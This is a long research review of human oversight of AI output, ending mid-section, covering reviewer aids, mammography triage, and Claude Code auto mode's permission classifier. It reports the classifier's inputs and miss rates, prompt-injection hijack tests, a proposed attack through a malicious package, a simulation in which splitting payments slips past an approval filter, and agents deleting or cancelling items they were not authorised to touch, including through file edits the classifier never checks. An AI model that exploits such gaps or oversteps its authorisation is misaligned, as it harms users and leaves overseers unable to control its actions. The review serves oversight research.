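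A later wave of the study suggests that evidence helps less once reviewers have more experience with the task. It drew on the same pool of reviewers, whose unassisted individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing sentences to them gave 90.3% accuracy with no assistance and 90.5% with evidence, so evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which included reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, lowered individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

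One likely explanation is that beginners who switch to the checker's answer were often wrong anyway, while practised reviewers are more likely to give up a correct answer. Practice may not explain the whole change, since the people who kept coming back may also have been better at the task or more interested in it.

This means a successful test of a fixed display can go out of date even if the tool doesn't change. If a developer had adopted the evidence display after the first experiments, it would later have slowed reviewers down for no gain, because every form of assistance made them take longer. Showing everything for the sake of transparency would have made the most experienced reviewers less accurate. A workforce with both new and experienced reviewers may need more than one display, and its managers would have to keep comparing assisted with unassisted work to know which reviewers need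 which display.

### Choosing arguments for a typical reader

An interface could also select evidence according to how the reviewer is likely to respond. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two prediction tasks. People read short profiles and judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A conventional statistical model gave recommendations, which were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a short comment on how each item in the profile, such as education or the seriousness of the charge, might bear on the recommendation.

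These comments alone did not help. In a first experiment with 284 people, neither showing all the comments at once nor showing them one by one in random order significantly changed accuracy or reliance on the recommendation.

Li and colleagues then built an algorithm to choose the comments. It first estimates the best answer by combining the model's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone. This is the target. A second model, fitted to people's behaviour in the first experiment, predicts how likely the reader is to choose the target before and after seeing each comment. The immediate value of a comment is

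value = log (probability of choosing the target after the comment / probability before it).

If a comment would raise the probability from 50% to 60%, its value is log 1.2, or about 0.18. A comment that pushes the reader away from the target has a negative value. The algorithm also accounts for the comments it could show next, and stops when it predicts no further gain. After each comment, the reader says whether they agree, and the algorithm updates its estimate of the reader's views. But that estimate starts from an average person, and the algorithm has no information about the reader's skill or experience.

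In a second experiment with 844 people, those who saw the selected comments relied significantly less on wrong recommendations than any other group that received recommendations. They were also more accurate than the other groups, though not significantly more than people who saw all the comments at once in the income task or people who saw no comments in the reoffending task. People shown the selected comments needed only two or three per case, compared with nearly five when the order was random. In a further test, the researchers gave the comparison groups the same number of comments, and the algorithm's choices still led to more accurate decisions, so the benefit came from which comments people saw as well as from having fewer to read.

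The algorithm steers the reader toward a target answer by selecting comments mostly from one side of the argument. About two thirds of the selected comments supported the recommendation when the target matched it, but only 11% to 15% did when the target differed. A reader who sees three reasons to doubt a recommendation may take them for a fair sample, although the algorithm selected them to support an answer set in advance.

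This makes the reader a poor check on the target. If the target is wrong, the algorithm will select the comments most likely to lead the reader to the same mistake. If the selection worked perfectly, the reader would always choose the target, so the organisation could use the target directly and save the reader's time. Selecting comments does improve accuracy, but partly by making human judgment more predictable, which is a disadvantage when human review is meant to catch the software's errors.

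Li and colleagues found it relatively easy to control which way the comments sway people, and they warn that someone with bad intentions could use the same method to make judges harsher towards particular groups.

### Adjusting to the reviewer's trust

A system can adapt to how much a reviewer trusts it without estimating the right answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people solve 30 problems in a row with a simulated AI assistant. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants chose an answer, saw the assistant's recommendation, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

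Doctors' trust in the AI assistant predicted their mistakes on the next problem. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor initially disagreed with the assistant.

The adaptive version adds an explanation supporting its recommendation if the last trust rating was below 5, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong if the rating was above 8. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. The supporting explanations reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31% when trust was low. Always showing either kind was less useful and sometimes made decisions worse. This fits the view that people stop reading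 a warning that always appears, as Skitka's students may have done with the word "Verify".

People with high trust also relied less on wrong advice when they had to wait ten seconds before making their final choice. Showing people with low trust a ten-second message that "the AI is thinking" made no useful difference.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the method with a real language model, a small version of Llama, and 30 laypeople in each group. When trust was high, people who had first given a different answer switched to the model's wrong answer 56.4% of the time without the adaptive explanations and 42.4% of the time with them. That is a useful reduction, but people still often switched to wrong answers.

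Earlier systems adapted to characteristics that hardly change during a task. Srinivasan and Thomason cite 2024 work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who adapted assistance to people's need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. A system can measure need for cognition once, before the task, while trust rises and falls as people see the assistant succeed and fail.

The obstacle is measuring how much the reviewer trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust after every problem, which would be tiresome over a working day. They also tried to infer trust from the record of each session, but the best method's estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.51), and no method reliably identified when trust was very high or very low. These methods also used information about whether the assistant had been right, which a real review tool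 would not have, because the reviewer's job is to find that out.

The experiment also covers only some of the errors a reviewer might miss. It measured reliance only when the person and the assistant first gave different answers, so it did not count cases where both made the same mistake. In practice, those shared errors are the most likely to get through. None of these systems adapts to a reviewer's skill, although the later DeepMind wave suggests that skill determines whether assistance helps at all.

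### The Swedish mammography trial

Outside the laboratory, the strongest evidence for routing comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which software determined how many radiologists would read their mammogram.

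*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all scans at each score. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists were told to call back the riskiest 1% of women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading. This order may have protected their independent search, because advice shown first can replace it.

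The table combines their results with those in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (2026). For that paper, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
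|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists and software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms did not rise significantly. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it is close to a joint catch rate.

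Interval cancers are this research's closest measure of what a filter hides, because they include cancers in scans that the software scored as low risk. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher), which is reassuring but less decisive than the detection figures. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that the new procedure was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

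Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance could explain part of the gap. Many of the additional cancers might also have otherwise appeared only at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. The harmless explanation seems less likely because Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early cancer, and most of the additional tumours were small invasive ones, which doctors would want to find early.

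MASAI tested routing together with marks on suspicious areas and an instruction to call back the riskiest women, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from routing. The marks and the instruction may have produced most of the additional detections, while routing saved most of the work. MASAI's routing was also much more cautious than DeepMind's. It removed the second radiologist from about nine scans in ten, but one radiologist still read every scan, whereas DeepMind's routing accepted 85% of verdicts without human review.

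Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on a Spanish study that went further. Its software excluded low-risk scans from human reading, which left radiologists with about a third of all scans. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but so did the share of women called back for further tests. The rise in detection is a net figure, so it does not by itself show how many cancers were in the scans that nobody read.

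The United Kingdom's National Health Service has begun recruiting for EDITH, a much larger trial of AI-assisted screening, and will invite nearly 700,000 women to take part, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

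## What happens when software filters the actions a person is asked to approve?

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and contact other services from a person's computer. The user reviews these actions and usually has to decide on each one before it happens. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked most users by default to approve every file change and command. A request might be a single line of code, and the user would choose yes or no.

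Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of requests. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after approving many requests. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. But many users also tried to escape the requests, which is a form of disuse. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

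Some requests are also hard for even an alert user to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports, and in 105 of them the user's review was part of the problem. The paper links 80 reports to users who had approved everything in advance and 31 to requests that told them too little. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but it does not show the script's contents, where any danger would be.

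### How auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most requests with a check by a second AI model, called the classifier. Each action goes through the following steps.

1. The user's own rules apply first. A user can always allow, always forbid or always ask about a particular kind of command.
2. Actions that only read or search files generally run at once.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic's reason is that the user can review them later through version control, which records every change to a project.
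4. Most other actions, including commands and network requests, go to the classifier. It makes a fast yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and decides.
5. An allowed action runs. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent asks the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

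The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It left out the results because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some of the facts. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

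In Anthropic's tests, the two-stage check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It also let through about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had consented to. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

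Auto mode spread quickly. It began as a preview for teams on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. From version 2.1.283 on, it is the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page. Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) shows that this version was out by late September. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

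### What the user no longer sees

DeepMind's routing sent the cases its checker was unsure about to human reviewers, whereas auto mode's classifier normally either allows an action or returns it to the agent without involving a person. Users get a notification when the classifier blocks an action and can open a list of recent blocks to approve a retry, but they get no request when it allows one. The commands stay in the session's log, but the agent no longer stops to let anyone read them.

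In the earlier formula, *r* is the share of errors that the interface shows a person for a decision. It is close to zero unless the user has written a rule that forces a request, so the joint catch rate before an action runs depends almost entirely on the classifier.

Users can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something seemed unusual. Interrupting only works while someone is watching, though. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions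 than it did under the old default. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees there would need half their work week to read all their agents' output afterwards.

The notifications also show users only part of how the classifier performs. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, and an engineer told Vorwerck that seeing auto mode block "at the right time" gave the team confidence to move quickly. Well-timed blocks suggest that the classifier raises few false alarms, but users can't tell from them how many dangerous actions it allows, because those actions produce no notification.

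### One dangerous command per session

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

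The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. The other cells in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
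| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this sample, testers caught a smaller share of the commands that the classifier missed (six of 116, or 5.2%) than of those it caught (137 of 937, or 14.6%). Anthropic does not report these percentages, which are calculated from its counts.

If people's catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses. A shortfall this large is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01 on a standard test), but with only six catches the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The test also treats every command as a separate case, and Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If the 116 misses came from two or three commands that happened to look harmless, the overlap might be quite different with another set.

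A command that looks routine could plausibly fool both a person and a model, which would explain the result. If so, a person would add less as a second check than expected from the two separate catch rates. If a person and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

This differs from DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, where people did better than the software on the sentences it was unsure about. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 116 commands are ones the classifier missed, not ones it was unsure about. People might do better on uncertain cases, but auto mode doesn't send them those. Anthropic's counts are evidence against a simpler arrangement, in which a person reviews the commands the classifier has allowed and is expected to catch the ones it missed.

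### Does fatigue explain the misses?

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. A decline would fit older experiments, in which people checked less after a long run without failures. But the announcement does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been people who approved everything quickly from the start, which would explain part of the drop.

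Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses. Testers who had seen few requests still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. If showing fewer requests kept everyone that alert, the catch rate would rise to only about 17%, compared with the classifier's 89%. The remaining misses must have other causes, such as requests that are hard to understand or testers who never expected to have to judge them.

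Reducing the number of requests also helps only if the ones that need review remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this in a simulation in which each request made the user more likely to approve the next one. The ranking of policies depended on how strong the researchers assumed this fatigue to be, so the simulation is weak evidence about real users. But it illustrates how an agent can avoid a filter without attacking it. When the policy required approval for large payments but set no limit on the total, splitting a payment into small ones succeeded every time, while it never succeeded when the policy limited the total.

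### How good is the evidence?

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for chance to explain, but how well it represents ordinary work is less clear. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files. Developers who know which database holds their customers' records might notice a threat to it that a stranger would miss. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

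The planted commands may have been unusually easy for the classifier to catch. It compares each action with what the user asked for, and a clearly dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task is likely to stand out. Agents' real mistakes often look like reasonable attempts to finish the task. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, compared with 17% of the real ones in Anthropic's earlier test, although the samples and the versions of auto mode differed.

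Each tester also faced only one planted command. This kept dangerous commands rare, as they are in real work, but the experiment cannot show whether a few people catch most of the dangerous commands or whether people improve after learning that they missed one. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in this experiment. The testers answered plenty of ordinary requests, so comparing these false alarm rates would have made the result more informative.

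Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that people on business plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Its second comparison, based on real sessions from May and June 2026, is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that allow the company to use their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

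Those percentages don't account for how often the system flagged each kind of session. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of flagged serious harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Manual sessions would then have more opportunities for serious harm, even if manual approval were the better safeguard.

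Outside firms also tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents through instructions hidden in the material the agents read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models already resisted nearly all of these attacks without the filter, the test leaves little room to measure what the filter adds.

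In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions. He suggests that an attack might get past the classifier through a software package containing instructions for the agent to download a second, malicious package before running its tests.

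None of these tests compares auto mode with a careful expert reviewing their own project. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August, it still recommended human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is consistent with the experiment if careful reviewers catch far more than the average tester. The experiment gives no figure for careful reviewers, so an organisation that relies on human review should find out whether its own reviewers are that careful.

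### Actions that never reach the classifier

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of weakness. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance of software systems. The agent had to delete old branches (separate lines of work on a project), cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, restart services or clear out stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the task, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent could touch.

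The researchers ran the requests in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items the user had not authorised it to change.

| Route | Unauthorised actions | Blocked | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the classifier | 91 | 27 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 0 | 51 | 100% |
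| All | 142 | 27 | 115 | 81.0% |

Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were file edits that the classifier never checked. In one example, an agent tried to cancel someone else's job. The classifier blocked it when it used the cluster's cancel command, but not when it deleted the same job from a file in the project folder. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to evade the check. It often edited the file because the usual command was unavailable.

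The test environment made this detour more common than it would be in many workplaces, because editing a local file doesn't normally cancel a job on a cluster. But many companies keep the settings of their live systems in project files. A user can review edits to these files through version control, as Anthropic intends, but the review may come too late if another program acts on the file immediately.

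Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed more than two thirds of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. These rates are much worse than Anthropic's, mainly because the test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. The classifier missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although differences between the tasks explain part of that gap. A command that deletes one colleague's branch looks routine, and recognising it as a mistake requires knowing whose branch it is. Anthropic's own examination of misses similarly found that the classifier was better at recognising dangerous commands than a lack of consent.

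The filter made little difference to how many whole tasks the agent completed safely. It completed 32.8% safely with auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks off, a difference of about four tasks out of 128. Most of the benefit came from the classifier stopping unauthorised restarts of live systems. Ji and colleagues used another AI model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

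The 81% figure applies to an earlier version of auto mode. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model by default and has it check for secrets or risky settings when the agent commits or uploads changed files. But the classifier still doesn't check edits inside the project folder as the agent makes them, except edits to a list of protected files, so part of the gap that Ji and colleagues found remains.

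AmPermBench did not test people either. A user might have caught some of these mistakes by knowing which jobs were their own, which the classifier often cannot tell. That knowledge matters more when instructions are vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on a second benchmark, with confirmation requests turned off. They changed the wrong item or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

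### Plans instead of single actions

Instead of filtering requests, software can ask people to approve larger decisions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project, writes a plan and waits for approval before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That may be true, but users can reject a plan without having caught an error. The option for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and invites the user to tell the agent what to change. People will choose it when they find a dangerous step, but also when they prefer another design or think of something to add. Anthropic doesn't say how many rejections were for each reason. Plans also give users more to disagree with than a routine command does, and people who choose to plan first may be those who want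 to discuss the work.

Users may also reject plans more often than single commands partly because plans give them better information, which a designer could provide for commands too. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval requests in working products display a raw command on a single line. An experiment could separate the effect of information from the effect of request type by planting the same error in a plan and in a command, with equally clear descriptions of its effects.

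People can also take an active part in large decisions and still follow the agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent to analyse data and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their explanations.

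Neither option was wrong in these decisions, so the trial measured deference rather than missed errors. Analysts might have resisted a bad option more often. Still, the trial gives reason to doubt that people will scrutinize a decision independently just because it is large enough to interest them.

Even a carefully checked plan covers only the agent's proposed actions. In Claude Code, one of the options for approving a plan also starts auto mode, so the plan may be the last thing the user decides on before the work is finished. A user could rightly approve a plan to delete old branches, and the agent could still delete a colleague's branch while carrying it out.

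## Which human-factors findings hold for people who supervise AI agents?

Operators in the classic experiments watched a few gauges and knew what a fault looked like. People who supervise coding agents often receive finished work and have to think of what could be wrong with it before they can check. This difference changes how several of the older findings apply, in some cases by removing a condition they depended on.

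### Complacency when the code looks fine

People who supervise AI agents also become complacent, but in a different form. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one failed the automatic checks and had a comment that exposed the problem, and one passed the checks but broke a requirement, which the researchers called a silent defect.

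A function had to pass the checks before participants could submit it, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

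Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that each solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve the defect (79%). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, so an organisation would learn little by asking its reviewers how confident they are.

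The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects.

| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved it (including two found in other ways) | 10 | 18 |

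Very few people skipped the review. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than they had to, but often they only reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks they produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. An experimenter who counted glances, as researchers did with gauges, would have recorded most people in these tasks as attentive. A reminder to check more often would not have helped them much, because they did not know what to test.

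The catch rate also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% in one task to 75% in another. The experiment does not test the classic explanation for complacency, a long run of success, because two of every three functions were faulty and the agent never built up a good record. The finding that Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions is a closer test of that explanation. One of the programmers said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort, so Moray and Inagaki's objection that checking less can be sensible applies to this experiment too.

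### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

If success makes people relax, an obvious failure should make them alert again. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after the visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when one correct function came in between. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the group with the intervening success had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

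The 9% rate also calls for caution because participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round resolved 39% of silent defects. If a failure raised alertness and one success wiped out the gain, the rate should have fallen back only to about 39%, so something else must have contributed, perhaps chance. The published counts also differ slightly. The overall rate after a visible failure was 40% of 35 tasks, or 14 resolved defects, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%.

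The improvement between rounds is better supported. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, a significant difference after adjusting for which task they had (p = 0.009). They did not check more often in the second round, but more of their checks led them to the defect. Seeing their own failures may have taught them what to look for. That would be more encouraging than the result of Skitka's training, after which students still missed just as many unannounced events. But everyone saw their results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

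### Gaze as a sign of reliance

An adaptive interface would need to detect poor checking before it could respond, and eye movements look promising for this in monitoring tasks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, tracked people's eyes as they monitored drones with an AI that suggested alarms. Gaze patterns distinguished people who verified the alarms appropriately from those who relied on them too much or too little. In a second study, a model based on these patterns reliably detected both kinds of poor reliance while people were still working, early enough for an interface to intervene.

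The silent-defect study's results for code are less hopeful. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart and breathing measures with a watch. Across all participants, those who resolved a defect moved their eyes less often and over shorter distances. But 16 people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and when the researchers compared each person's success with their own miss, these differences in eye movement disappeared. The difference in fixation rate, or how often the eye pauses on one spot, reversed. The watch data did not distinguish successes from misses.

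The two results are compatible. Someone who verifies a drone alarm has to look at that drone's data, and looking is most of the check, but a programmer can stare at the faulty line without noticing that the function never subtracts refunds. Software could instead record whether the programmer had looked at the faulty line, but software that could identify that line could report the defect itself.

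Gaze also means different things depending on whether the AI is right. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 54 people judged whether claims were true with no advice, correct AI advice or incorrect AI advice. The relationship between their eye movements and how confident or mentally loaded they felt shifted across the three conditions, and a model trained on all three together did not consistently work in each. The researchers also tried a separate model for each condition, but a working review tool could not do this, because choosing the right model would require knowing in advance whether the advice was wrong.

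Prediction is also weak for new users. Selim (2026) used gaze to predict whether 30 people disagreed with captions from a simulated AI system. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for agreement and disagreement, was 68.4% for models fitted to the individual and 57.0% for general ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with one output in ten, and the individually fitted model identifies both agreement and disagreement correctly 68.4% of the time. Out of 100 outputs, it would correctly flag about seven disagreements and wrongly flag about 28 agreements, so four flags in five would be false. Detecting disagreement also wouldn't reveal the errors a reviewer misses, because a reviewer who disagrees has already noticed a possible problem.

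Time was a better sign in the programming study. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. On the resolved defects, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair, though, since anyone who found a defect then had to fix it. A tool that flagged every quick review would catch some careless ones but also bother many people who had quickly and correctly approved good code.

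Physiological triggers may therefore carry over to work in which checking mostly means looking. For reviewing code they have so far failed.

### Work that people cannot take back

The manual interludes in flight simulators depended on operators who could do the task well by hand, and supervisors of AI agents often can't. In the silent-defect study, beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The trend was significant, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

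One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues reported understanding the expected output but not all of the implementation, and so accepting the code and running the tests. Returning the function to someone in that position would not give them ten minutes of successful work. They might write a worse function, and they would not see what a correct one looked like.

Even an expert may not have time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents generate intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Doing the work by hand would usually take longer still. If an agent does in one hour what would take a person *k* hours, and the person takes back a share *s* of it, the person needs

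*s* × *k* hours for every hour the agent works.

With *k* = 8, the person would spend 24 minutes of every hour taking back 5% of the work. With three such agents in parallel, this would take 72 minutes per hour, leaving no time to review the other 95%.

Hand-backs can therefore help only where the person can do the task and the returned share is small. An organisation could still set aside some unaided work as practice, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular exercises without AI so that reviewers keep their expertise. Such practice has a different aim from improving monitoring within a single session. The silent-defect study did not test whether writing one function by hand makes a programmer better at spotting faults in the agent's next one.

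### Situation awareness without a list of facts

Situation awareness applies to supervising AI agents with little change. A reviewer who does not know what an agent has done, why it matters or what the agent is likely to do next will struggle to step in. SAGAT, a test that pauses the task and asks people what is happening, is harder to transfer because the experimenter has to decide beforehand which facts a competent person ought to know.

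*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, uses air traffic control as an example and lists what controllers should monitor: alerts about conflicting flights, predicted trajectories, unexpected weather, error reports, and discrepancies with other sources such as the strips that record each flight. Controllers also learn in training what the signals mean and how the system might fail. An experimenter can turn this material into questions with right answers. The drone-highlighting software of Klößner and colleagues depended on a similar list, because its designers had fixed the icons and their weights.

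Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot list every sequence of actions or every failure for an agent with an open-ended task, because they build such agents to work in many contexts without step-by-step instructions. The relevant information is scattered across the agent's reasoning, plans, tool calls and messages, and some of it changes or disappears. It may be impossible in practice to determine even why the agent chose a particular tool, and an experimenter who asks a supervisor that question can't grade the reply without knowing the answer.

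An experimenter could still ask about what the logs record, such as which files the agent changed and which tests it ran. In the billing task, a participant could answer all of those questions correctly without knowing that the function ignored refunds. An experimenter who knew about the defect could ask about refunds directly, but that would reveal where to look. Freezing the task is also a problem if the agent works overnight, because the reviewer isn't following events as they happen.

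So the test should work for narrow tasks with agreed facts but fails for open-ended ones. Dissanayake and colleagues avoided this difficulty by planting defects and counting how many of them participants resolved. This method measures detection directly and requires an agreed list of errors rather than of everything a reviewer should know. It doesn't show what participants understood about the rest of the code, where a different error might have been.

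### Learning a machine that keeps changing

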